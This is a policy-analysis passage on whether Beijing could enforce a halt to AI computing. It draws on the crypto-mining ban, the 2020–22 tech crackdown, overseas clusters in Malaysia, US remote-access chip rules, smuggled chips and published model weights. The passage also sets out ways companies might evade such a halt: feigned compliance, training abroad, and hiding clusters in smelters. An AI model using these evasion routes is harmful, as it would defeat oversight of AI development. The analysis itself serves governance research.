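The newest rules cover the source of data centers' electricity. New data centers in the national hubs are supposed to get at least 80% of their power from renewable sources, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). Since July 2026, a national plan has also required developers to plan new data centers together with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026). Ma interprets the energy plan for 2026–30 as a shift toward planners using computing's electricity demand to absorb surplus wind and solar power.

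As a result, some sites are partly leaving the grid. In Zhongwei, a hub city in Ningxia, a China Mobile data center has taken power directly from a 500-megawatt solar farm since May 2026, and a 1.5-gigawatt wind farm is to supply the cluster at night. City officials also plan a platform that adjusts computing and power supply to each other. If it could move or delay computing jobs when the wind drops, it could in principle also delay them on an official's order, but Xinhua gives no details of how it would work.

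### From mines to AI clusters

Cryptocurrency mines shut down as soon as the power fails because few miners pay for backup, but data centers can keep running on batteries and generators. Chinese design standards call for about 12 hours of fuel at top-grade sites, and trucks can bring more. An order to cut power that reached only the grid company might therefore take a day or longer to shut down a data center.

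Direct lines from wind and solar farms only partly protect data centers from state power cuts. A subsidiary of Datang, a central state power company, runs the solar and wind projects in Zhongwei. Officials could order it to disconnect the data center there, just as Sichuan's officials ordered generating companies to cut off cryptocurrency mines. A private developer with its own panels and batteries would be harder to cut off, but even a battery as large as China Mobile's at Qaidam runs down within hours.

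Abrupt cuts also do more harm to an AI cluster than to a mine. Luxor's chief operating officer told Philpot that miners can power down instantly when electricity is short, which AI facilities can't yet do. Training software saves its progress at intervals, so a sudden cut normally loses hours of work rather than the whole model. The bigger risks are failed components, chips that overheat if the cooling stops first, and disturbance to the grid when a site drawing hundreds of megawatts drops off at once. Engineers therefore have good reason to ask for a few hours to shut down in order, though a reluctant owner can use the same risks as an excuse to ask for more.

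Officials raised electricity prices to put pressure on cryptocurrency miners, but higher prices would barely affect an AI company. Only disconnecting its power would make much difference. Electricity makes up 60% to 70% of a data center's operating costs, according to Xinhua, but that excludes the cost of the chips. An H100-class chip uses about 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs around 4,400 yuan at 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price would add another 4,400 yuan a year to the cost of running a chip that costs well over 100,000 yuan to buy.

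A large AI cluster is harder to hide than a cryptocurrency mine because it draws all its power in one place and appears in energy review records. Smaller inference centers could more easily hide as some miners did, with the added advantage that an AI server in an ordinary data center arouses no suspicion.

The greatest difference between mining and AI computing is political. The 2021 notice described mining as an industry that uses a lot of energy and contributes little to the economy, and few officials lost anything by closing it. AI computing is a national priority. In Zhongwei, for example, city officials say the computing centers serve more than 4,900 companies, and cutting their power would shut down the industry on which those officials have built their plans. The mining ban is therefore good evidence that provincial governments can find large sites and cut their power within days of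 a signal from Beijing, but little evidence of how they would treat an industry they want to keep.

Sichuan's 2022 order is better evidence on that point. On a day's notice, the province stopped factories it had promised to protect, including suppliers to global carmakers and phone companies. Everyone could feel the emergency, and officials knew it would end when the rain came. The stoppage lasted less than two weeks. An AI halt would be based on a danger that most local officials had never seen, and would have no date for turning the machines back on.

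## Case histories from the 2020–2022 tech crackdown

Most of the cryptocurrency miners whose electricity was cut off in 2021 had little political influence. To stop AI, Beijing would have to give orders to some of the richest private companies in China. The best record of how it treats such companies is the technology crackdown of late 2020 to 2022. Regulators halted the stock-market debut of Ant Group, the payments and lending affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, and later fined Alibaba for abusing its market power. They ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app and ended most for-profit tutoring in school subjects. MIIT also penalized Alibaba's cloud division, the only one of these cases that involved a data-center operator.

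| Case | Trigger | First order | Time until it took effect | Legal basis cited | Final penalty | Time to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Founder's speech criticising regulators, 24 October 2020 | Halt the listing, 3 November 2020 | Same day | Stock exchange rules | 7.123 billion yuan | 32 months |
| Alibaba | Exclusive deals with merchants since 2015 | End the exclusivity, 10 April 2021 | At once on paper, 107 days after the case opened | Anti-Monopoly Law, Art. 17 | 18.228 billion yuan | 3.5 months to the fine, 44 to the end of supervision |
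| Didi | New York listing, 30 June 2021 | Stop registering new users, 2 July 2021 | Same day | National Security Law, Cybersecurity Law | 8.026 billion yuan, plus 1 million each for two executives | Over 12 months to the fine, 18 to new registrations |
| School tutoring | Party policy on pupils' workload | Become non-profit, 24 July 2021 | About five months | Joint Party and State Council policy document | None; most companies left the market | About seven months for most closures |
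| Alibaba Cloud | Late report of a software flaw, 2021 | Six-month suspension from an MIIT partnership, 22 December 2021 | Same day | Duty to report flaws | The suspension itself | Six months, if MIIT kept to its schedule |

### Ant Group and Alibaba

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant, complained at a summit in Shanghai that regulators were too focused on preventing financial risk, according to The Economist's *Ant agonises* (2020). Ant was about to sell roughly $37 billion of shares in what would have been the largest listing ever. On 2 November four financial regulators summoned Ma, and the banking regulator published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of every loan they made jointly with a bank. The rules threatened the products behind 39% of Ant's revenue, Huanqiu reported.

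The next day, less than 48 hours before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cited the regulators' interview with Ma and a change in the regulatory environment. The most visible change was a set of draft rules that had no legal force yet. On 5 November, Ant and its underwriters called off the share sale and refunded investors. The exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) presented the cancellation as the company's own decision.

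Ant's restructuring took much longer. From April 2021 it had to become a financial holding company, with capital rules similar to a bank's. Ma agreed in January 2023 to give up control, and the central bank announced the fine that July. The amount also took months to settle. Reuters' sources had put the fine at about 5 billion yuan in April and later at 8 billion or more, according to *China Ends Ant Group's Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M* (Xu, 2023).

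The State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition law, opened a case against Alibaba the day after the exchange halted Ant's listing. The case concerned Alibaba's failure to report its purchase of shares in a department-store group, a deal that had begun in March 2014. Alibaba waived its right to a hearing, and the regulator issued its penalty decision within six weeks.

On 24 December the agency opened the larger case, about contracts and penalties that kept merchants from selling on rival platforms. It sent Alibaba the charges on 6 April 2021 and announced its decision four days later, because the company had again waived its defence, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, and the law allowed up to 10%. Alibaba had 60 days to appeal but accepted the fine within a day, as JURIST's *China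 fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation’s largest antitrust penalty* (2021) reported.

Alibaba's executives said the penalty would not materially affect the business, and its shares rose. But the regulator had also sent the company a letter of "administrative guidance" with instructions that went beyond what it had investigated, including to file compliance reports for three years. The regulator did not close the case until 30 August 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation Investigation into Alibaba Group*.

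### Didi

Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after regulators had warned it to wait. Two days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced a cybersecurity review of the company and barred it from registering new users during the review. DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021) includes the text of the announcement.

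On 4 July 2021 the CAC told the app stores of Apple, Huawei, Xiaomi and others to stop offering Didi's app, according to Benzinga's *China Orders Removal Of DiDi App From Stores Over Data Protection* (2021). The following week it ordered the removal of 25 more Didi apps, and on 16 July officials from seven agencies entered the company's offices, according to Cheng and Ouyang's *On-site cybersecurity scan of Didi begins* (2021).

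CAC could remove Didi's app without the company's help because a handful of app stores controlled its distribution. Riders who already had the app could still book cars. CAC never ordered the servers switched off, which would have stranded passengers and cost drivers their income.

The legal basis was a poor fit because cybersecurity reviews were designed for critical infrastructure operators' purchases of network equipment, and this case concerned users' data and a foreign listing. The CAC later rewrote the rules, and from February 2022 platforms that held data on more than a million users needed a review before listing abroad.

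The size of Didi's fine also depended on a law that took effect four months after the review began. *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing's rectification of tech sector* (Brussee, MERICS) puts the fine at over 4% of annual revenue. Of the data laws that CAC cited, only the Personal Information Protection Law allowed a fine that large.

CAC's explanation of the Didi fine suggests that inspections may not give regulators control over what a company's computers do. According to Webster's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022), officials accused Didi of ignoring explicit instructions, pretending to comply and evading supervision. They said the violations began in June 2015 and were still continuing, so by CAC's own account Didi kept mishandling data for a year after inspectors entered its offices. CAC had reason to make Didi look as bad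 as possible, and it kept the national security findings secret. Still, a company could similarly pretend to comply with an order to stop training a model.

The case also gives the best available hint about facility (d), the rented cluster in Johor. Chinese regulators have no authority over the New York Stock Exchange, yet in May 2022 Didi told the exchange that it would delist. Compliance Week describes the move as reportedly related to the investigation. Pressure on managers in China can therefore make a company give up something valuable abroad, though here it took almost eleven months. Didi did not get permission to register new users again until January 2023, half a year after it was fined.

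### The end of for-profit tutoring

Tutoring is the only one of these cases in which the state ended the business itself. On 24 July 2021 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published a policy on homework and private tutoring for children in the nine years of compulsory schooling. Companies that taught school subjects had to become non-profits. They could not raise money on the stock market or teach these subjects at weekends or during holidays. Copies had circulated the day before, when several tutoring companies listed in New York lost more than half their value.

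Singer and Sheehan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, cite the tutoring ban as an example of the government's willingness to destroy an industry worth tens of billions of dollars. The large listed tutoring companies stopped teaching the subjects covered by the ban at the end of 2021. In February 2022 the education ministry reported that more than nine in ten of the in-person tutoring businesses covered by the policy had gone.

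The state therefore needed about five months, rather than days, to end an activity spread over more than 100,000 businesses. Some teaching moved into private homes, where inspectors had trouble finding it, and the education ministry did not issue national rules on penalties for illegal tutoring until 2023. Small inference centers would be easier to find than tutors working in private homes.

### The Alibaba Cloud suspension

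The case closest to cloud regulation began in November 2021, when Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, discovered a flaw in Log4j that let attackers take over computers remotely. Log4j is a free tool, maintained by the Apache Software Foundation, that programs use to record their activity. Chen told Apache about the flaw on 24 November. ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* reports that MIIT heard about it from someone else on 9 December.

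Rules in force since September 2021 required Alibaba Cloud to inform MIIT of the Log4j flaw within two days, CPO Magazine reports. The company may have been able to argue that the duty wasn't its own, since the rules put it on the supplier of the flawed product, and Log4j was Apache's. But many of Alibaba's own services used Log4j. On 22 December Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, after which the ministry would decide whether to readmit it based on what it had done to improve. Alibaba Cloud said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was.

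Alibaba Cloud's services kept running. The suspension covered only the partnership, and Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021) mentions no restriction on the company's licence, sales or customers. MIIT doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its review in 2022.

MIIT acted 13 days after learning of the flaw. Its sanction took some prestige from the company but lost it no customers and shut down no servers. The offence may have been too small for a harsher penalty, or the ministry may have been unwilling to disrupt China's largest cloud provider to punish it. The case is not enough to tell which, but this is the only publicly known penalty from the crackdown aimed at an operator of facility (b), the rented cloud or colocation site.

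### Quick orders and slow settlements

The state acted fastest when it could stop something through an intermediary. One exchange could suspend Ant's Shanghai listing, and a few app stores could remove Didi. Both orders took effect within a day or so. Ending an activity at many separate businesses took months. Agreeing on final terms took from three and a half months, for a company that waived its defence, to more than two and a half years.

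If officials halted AI computing, the wait for a resolution would matter to companies as much as the sudden order to stop. If officials told a developer to stop a training run and the case went like Didi's, the developer would wait over a year to learn the penalty and longer for permission to resume. By then, competitors would have released several generations of models. A company that expects such a wait has good reason to obey visibly while quietly keeping some computing going, or to use all its influence in the first week.

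In most of these cases, officials also blocked new activity and let existing operations continue. They stopped Ant's listing before its shares began trading, while its existing loans and payments continued. Didi could not register new users but kept its existing ones. MIIT did the same in its 2017 campaign against unlicensed hosting companies. Officials who followed this pattern would find it much easier to forbid a new training run than to interrupt one already under way.

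Measuring the time between an order and its effect also makes regulators look faster than they were, because it leaves out the years before the state decided to act. Alibaba had imposed exclusivity on merchants since 2015, and CAC traced Didi's violations back to the same year, so regulators took more than five years to act in each case.

These cases became famous because the state chose to act. Nobody outside the government knows how many companies quietly complied after a warning in those years, and counting them would make the state look more effective. There is also no count of the companies that ignored a warning and went unpunished. Didi's defiance is public only because CAC punished it, and the penalty for Alibaba Cloud became known through a newspaper. Officials did not order a data center switched off in any of these cases, so the delays in the table are for other kinds of orders,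 most of them technically simpler.

### Why the crackdown came suddenly and then eased

According to one interpretation, the crackdown shows that the Chinese state can act decisively. The leadership identified companies that had grown too powerful, and several agencies enforced its decision. The speed of the orders supports this interpretation, as does the fact that none of the companies challenged a penalty in court. On this view, Beijing tolerated the earlier violations because it wanted the companies to grow, and could have stopped them at any time.

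The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulation moves in cycles. Top leaders depend on information from subordinates, and agencies hesitate to confront companies that bring growth and have political support, so problems build up for years. When the leaders signal their displeasure, agencies rush to prove their loyalty and go too far, because courts, legislators and the press do little to restrain them. Once markets fall and jobs are lost, the leaders retreat, and companies begin testing the limits again.

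The dates fit her account well. Regulators began treating an unreported share purchase from 2014 as urgent the day after Ant's listing collapsed. Three days after opening its review of Didi, CAC opened reviews of three more apps, according to Inside Privacy. After the Alibaba decision, three agencies summoned 34 technology companies and told them to comply with competition law. The Alibaba fine fits less well, because the agency doesn't appear to have been out of control. It followed the statute, set the fine well below the maximum and ordered a remedy the company could tolerate.

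Singer and Sheehan argue instead that the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically and economically strong, and loosens it when it feels vulnerable. In their account, growth of 8.4% in 2021 made the leadership confident enough to carry out the crackdown. Then growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, the United States restricted chip exports, and the release of ChatGPT that November showed that Chinese AI had fallen behind.

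Falling share prices added to the pressure. Deutsche Welle (2023) reported that the campaign had erased more than $1 trillion from the market value of China's internet companies, while CPO Magazine cites an estimate that the new rules of 2021 erased about $3 trillion. The totals cover different companies and periods, and neither separates the effects of the crackdown from those of the pandemic or higher interest rates abroad.

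By July 2023, regulators were publicly easing the crackdown. When they fined Ant that month, they said that most of the problems in technology companies' financial businesses had been solved and that they would move to "normalised supervision", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023). The same month, CAC issued its generative AI measures, having dropped some of the strictest demands in its April draft after scholars and companies objected.

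These accounts lead to different expectations about a halt to AI computing. If the crackdown showed state capacity, Beijing could impose a halt early and maintain it. If Zhang is right, officials would probably act only after visible harm, then close far more than necessary and start making exceptions within a year or two. If Singer and Sheehan are right, much would depend on the race with the United States, since a leadership that thinks it is behind has the most to lose from stopping. Zhang's account seems to me to fit the evidence best on when regulators act, though it explains less about whether large companies obey them.

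### How companies have behaved since

Informal pressure failed in at least one major case, when Didi listed in New York despite reported warnings. Ma was confident enough to criticise regulators in public days before he needed their goodwill. Since the crackdown, large companies have been much more careful. Baidu released its Ernie Bot chatbot to invited users only in March 2023 and opened it to the public at the end of August, once the generative AI measures were in force and officials had cleared it. Companies still push back, but in private and before a rule is final. Singer and Sheehan report that Baidu and others lobbied quietly against the draft measures.

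That caution should help Beijing with facility (c), the self-use data center, when its owner also has a consumer business. CAC could have the owner's chatbot removed from app stores within days, and the owner knows from Didi's experience how long it might take to return. That threat might persuade managers to pause a training run.

Deterrence seems weaker where violations are harder to see, as with unlicensed sales of AI computing and restricted Nvidia chips. Managers who would never defy CAC over a public app may judge that regulators won't ask about a rack of servers. The crackdown also gave companies a reason to keep some assets where Beijing can't quickly enforce its orders, although American export controls are probably a much stronger reason why Chinese developers rent chips abroad.

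## Estimates of compute that Beijing cannot easily reach

Officials can use licences, ownership, electricity and political pressure only on companies and buildings they can find, and most of these tools work only in mainland China. But Chinese AI developers also use computing in other countries, smugglers have brought in chips that may not appear on any official list, and some developers have published models that anyone can run on their own hardware. Researchers have estimated the overseas computing and the smuggled chips from press reports, court files and trade statistics, but the estimates have wide ranges.

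### Computing power abroad

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them abroad, has some independent support. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and likely access to Western clouds, and reached about 2.7 million. Another estimated how much computing China's AI services need and reached 2.8 million, according to ChinaTalk. The two compared results only after both had finished, although the second analyst acknowledges that their errors could happen to match. Their agreement also only weakly supports the overseas figure, because a count of workloads doesn't show where the chips are.

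*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents from cloud providers. The article starts from the roughly 16 million that American providers hold and allows for what American AI labs rent, so its upper figure is the most that Chinese customers could conceivably use and is probably far above what they do use. If the providers track the true number, they don't publish it.

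The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance is deploying 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia (The Online Citizen, *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia*, 2026). *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) lists two more deals. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia. A B200 has a little more than twice the computing power of an H100, so the three reported deals total about 120,000 H100-equivalents. That is an eighth of ChinaTalk's overseas figure, and the rest would have to come from many other deals.

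Contracted data-center capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Structure Research figures in Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026). McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover* attributes 30% of the demand from big cloud companies in East and Southeast Asia, excluding mainland China, to Chinese firms. If the same share applied to Johor, Chinese firms would have about 700 megawatts there, enough for some 550,000 H100-class chips. But the contracts include unbuilt halls and ordinary cloud servers, so the real number of chips is probably much lower.

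Chinese companies use the overseas chips mainly for training, the work a halt order would most likely target. People in the data-center industry told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies now "train abroad, infer at home", using data centers in China for the less demanding job of answering users. *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao models were developed at least partly this way. Non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia own the overseas data centers. If Beijing halted every AI site in China, chatbots would go offline, but some of the most advanced training runs abroad would still have power.

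### What Beijing can do about a cluster in Malaysia

China would have to ask Malaysia for help with facility (d), the rented cluster in Johor, because Malaysia's government has authority over the building, the electricity and the staff. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit for moving advanced American chips out of the country, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. In November 2026 the trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

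Beijing can also act through the Chinese companies that rent these clusters. Their engineers in China submit jobs over the network and can end them the same way. If ByteDance's managers agreed, a government call to its Beijing headquarters could stop a training run in Malaysia within an hour, without any action by the data center's owner.

If the managers refused, officials could investigate the company, bar executives from leaving the country and stop banks from sending the rent abroad. Blocking the rent would take time to have an effect. Tan reports that many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, and a landlord is unlikely to disconnect a large customer over one late payment. ByteDance could also pay with money it earns outside China.

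The best evidence of Beijing's reach over companies that have left is Manus, a Chinese AI-agent start-up that had moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. China's commerce ministry reviewed the deal, and a security review led by the NDRC then reversed it, according to ChinaTalk (2026). Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge*, takes the case as a sign of how hard it is to regulate Chinese companies, staff and technology once they go offshore. Both readings are reasonable, since Beijing got its way, but only after the company had left and a foreign buyer had signed. The process took months, and it is easier to verify that a sale has been undone than that a computer program has stopped running.

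Verification is the main weakness of this route. Chinese inspectors cannot enter a Malaysian data center to count idle chips, so they would have to trust the company's records or persuade the landlord to share its logs. CAC accused Didi of pretending to comply while inspectors were in its Beijing offices, and a company could do this more easily with machines 4,000 kilometers away.

### Washington's control over the same chips

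The United States has more influence over the operators of these overseas clusters, because almost all of them depend on Nvidia chips. Until late 2026 it hardly used that influence. American rules restricted chip shipments to China but allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips in other countries, and even in the United States.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department treat remote use of a chip as an export and require a licence for it. HeadTopics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity*, summarising a November Reuters report, says the bill had not yet passed the Senate. By then Chinese companies expected tougher rules because of a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of helping Chinese customers get restricted chips. Megaspeed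 denies diverting any. Three people told Reuters that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington acted, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November without new legislation. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data center will use them to provide Chinese companies with computing above a threshold, which The Vanguard USA reports is equal to about 750 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", so operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among connected sites. ByteDance's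 Malaysian cluster is about a hundred times the threshold.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data center needs American permission if it later starts using such chips for Chinese customers on this scale. Data centers that already had Chinese customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions".

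The market responded within days. Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Asian operators that had counted on Chinese customers began offering their spare capacity to American buyers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, though prices had already been falling in October. Both price claims come from the head of a start-up that is building an exchange for computing.

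If a tenant wanted to keep computing, Washington's rule would probably work better than a Chinese order to the tenant, because the landlord can disconnect the tenant and has a strong reason to. If the tenant cooperated, Beijing could act faster. American officials may also know more about what is running. Tan notes that US surveillance law lets agencies collect intelligence on foreigners from American cloud providers, which China cannot do.

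American controls also have gaps. Exporters do not need a licence for chips destined for commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, so ByteDance could claim that some of its clusters run only these systems. Customers can also hide behind shell companies. Tan doubts that the bureau has enough staff to check, since it already struggles to enforce the rules on physical chips. Renting chips inside the United States is another loophole, which the Senate could close by passing the bill.

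Washington's rule is also meant to slow Chinese AI rather than halt it, and the chips that Chinese customers give up keep running for other customers. If the rule led Chinese developers to move their training home, Beijing would gain control over it, because a training run moved from Johor to Inner Mongolia would depend on a Chinese grid company.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents that had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reporting, then allowed for undetected smuggling. The low end is therefore fairly solid, while the median depends on an assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected.

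Other methods give partial checks. The American security think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS's researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares trade statistics and finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference would buy about 80,000 chips, at around $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server. That is a small part of 660,000, but it covers only one route.

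The trade figures suggest that Beijing may know about many of these chips. The gap exists because Chinese customs recorded servers that Malaysia did not. Smuggling an Nvidia chip breaks American law, and for years a Chinese buyer had little reason to hide it from Chinese officials. HeadTopics reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought restricted H200 chips in October 2026, and that reporters learned of the purchase from public procurement records, which Chinese officials could also see.

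Buyers now have more reason for secrecy. Since late 2025 officials have ordered state-funded projects to use Chinese chips, so an owner who admits to having Nvidia chips could lose a subsidy. HeadTopics reports that traders have also been stockpiling restricted chips for fear of an American crackdown. Chips in a warehouse use no electricity, so they don't show up in energy inspections. Nobody has estimated how many of the 660,000 are missing from China's own registers, which matters more for a halt than the total.

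### Surplus centers in towns and counties

Officials in Beijing know about local governments' data centers but can't easily control how many they build. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes towns and counties competing for projects that once went to big cities. Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, announced in July 2026 that it would spend 100 billion yuan on a computing park on a barren island. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first half of a 5-billion-yuan center meant for training AI models.

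That same month, Trivium China reported the rumors of central limits on unapproved local building. Shatian's plan suggests that a town leader who expected a reward for growth saw little risk in announcing a huge project while the ministries were urging restraint. It does not prove defiance, since Shatian may well have had approval.

Officials have published no national figure for idle AI chips. The closest is the 71.4% utilization rate for computing facilities in mid-2026. If that rate applied to the 13.73 million racks in service at the end of 2025, about 3.9 million were empty. A company whose site had closed could in theory move its servers into that space. But most of it would be useless for AI, because a standard rack supplies 2.5 kilowatts and a single server with eight H100s needs about 10.

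A half-empty center is also the easiest kind to close, since few customers would complain. But its owners need the income, so they might take in a customer from a province that enforced the halt more strictly. Some local officials acted against bitcoin mines much faster than others in 2021, and hidden mines still draw gigawatts. Officials also have much better customer data in some places, such as Xiamen, than in others.

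### Published models and the draft export controls

A trained model consists of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's help. Most leading Chinese AI companies publish their weights, so copies of their models are already on servers and laptops around the world.

Running even a very large model takes little hardware compared with training it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, a common way to save space, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of three servers with eight H100s each. Beijing could stop Moonshot from offering the model online in China and from training its successor. It could also make Chinese download sites remove the file, but it could not delete the copies that foreigners already have.

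In October 2026 the Chinese government took its first big step toward controlling what leaves the country. On 16 October the commerce ministry published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its export-control catalogue. It would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of any model that meets one of three conditions:

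- Its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure, such as overall performance or how often users worldwide call on it.

ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the second threshold and none above the first. The third threshold is the vaguest, because the draft does not name a ranking body and rankings disagree. Models already public are exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish their next ones before the rule becomes final.

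The ministry opened the draft for a month of comments but put one part into force at once. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. Exports include selling a technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it abroad, or handing control of it to a foreign owner, as Manus tried to do. ChinaTalk found no earlier case of the ministry requiring registration while a list was still a draft, and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license.

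Exporters must also describe on the form any export they make without a contract. ChinaTalk reads this as a possible reference to publishing weights or sharing code within a corporate group. If officials took it that way, the register could help Beijing oversee offshore computing. A company that trains a model in Malaysia has to send its code there and bring the finished weights home. If exporting the code required a licence, Beijing could refuse it before a training run started, which it cannot do under any of its data-center rules. But the draft doesn't clearly treat sending code to a company's own rented servers as an export, and most of its AI provisions seem designed to protect trade secrets and state security.

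### What a halt would cost the officials who ordered it

Beijing has given up computing power before when another goal mattered more. After President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly wanted to buy 400,000 of them. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the purchase would have equaled more than a fifth of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates are in China. In January Chinese customs told Nvidia that the chips could not enter the country. Later that month officials said companies could buy them but should put Chinese chips first. By March American officials said none had been sold, according to The Online Citizen.

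This is good evidence that the leadership will overrule the country's richest companies on computing. But refusing a shipment doesn't interrupt anyone's service, and it helped Chinese chipmakers, whom Beijing wants to support. A halt would interrupt services everywhere and help no domestic industry.

A halt to training would fall hardest on the people who had to enforce it. A leader in Shatian who has promised an island full of servers by 2030 would have to close the project that was supposed to advance his career. Security officials would worry about falling behind the United States, especially if American companies kept training. The army might not have to stop, because it answers to the Central Military Commission rather than MIIT or a provincial government. These incentives would matter most before a decision and in the months after it, when officials would ask for exemptions.

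### Whether frontier training could hide

One counterargument is that small leaks hardly matter, because training an advanced model takes a large cluster and large clusters are hard to hide. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the claim that training takes a large cluster. It argues that the AI race depends on how many chips a country can use for one model, not on its national total. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Chinese-made chips in 2025 were spread among many developers and often defective, which made large training runs harder.

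The size of the cluster needed can be roughly estimated from the compute used in training and the speed of the chips. The biggest Chinese models took about 2×10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, and large training runs achieve roughly a third of that.

| Cluster | Power needed | Time to train China's largest models so far | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> calculations |
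|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H100s | 2.5 MW | 11 months | 4.5 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 12.5 MW | 2 months | 11 months |
| ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia | About 70 MW | 8 days | 6 weeks |
| 100,000 H100s | 125 MW | 1 week | 5 weeks |

The reply mostly holds inside China. Only the 52 centers with more than 10,000 chips could have trained one of these models in a few months, and many of them would need longer because their Huawei chips are slower than an H100. Even the 2,000-chip cluster would exceed the size at which Shanghai inspects energy use. It could still train a model to match today's largest Chinese ones if it ran unnoticed for most of a year, but each new generation takes more computing, so small clusters would soon be too slow.

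CSIS suggests that the Chinese state could hide a large cluster from the United States inside an aluminium smelter or an industrial park. This is plausible, since a big smelter uses hundreds of megawatts and 10,000 chips would add only a few percent to that. But a company hiding a cluster from Beijing would need the smelter's managers, the local grid company and probably the local government to keep quiet. Splitting a training run among several smaller sites would make each one harder to spot, although the links between them would go through the state carriers.

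Beijing has less control over compute abroad. ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia could take about a week to train a model as large as any China has released, and Beijing can only ask the company to stop. Until US licensing forces Chinese customers out of such data centers, the gap in Beijing's control will be largest for the most advanced training.

Ordinary use of AI doesn't need large clusters. With 2,400 smuggled chips, someone could run 100 copies of a published model the size of Kimi K3, each on three servers that together draw about 30 kilowatts. Inspectors would be looking for sites that use about as much power as a large restaurant.

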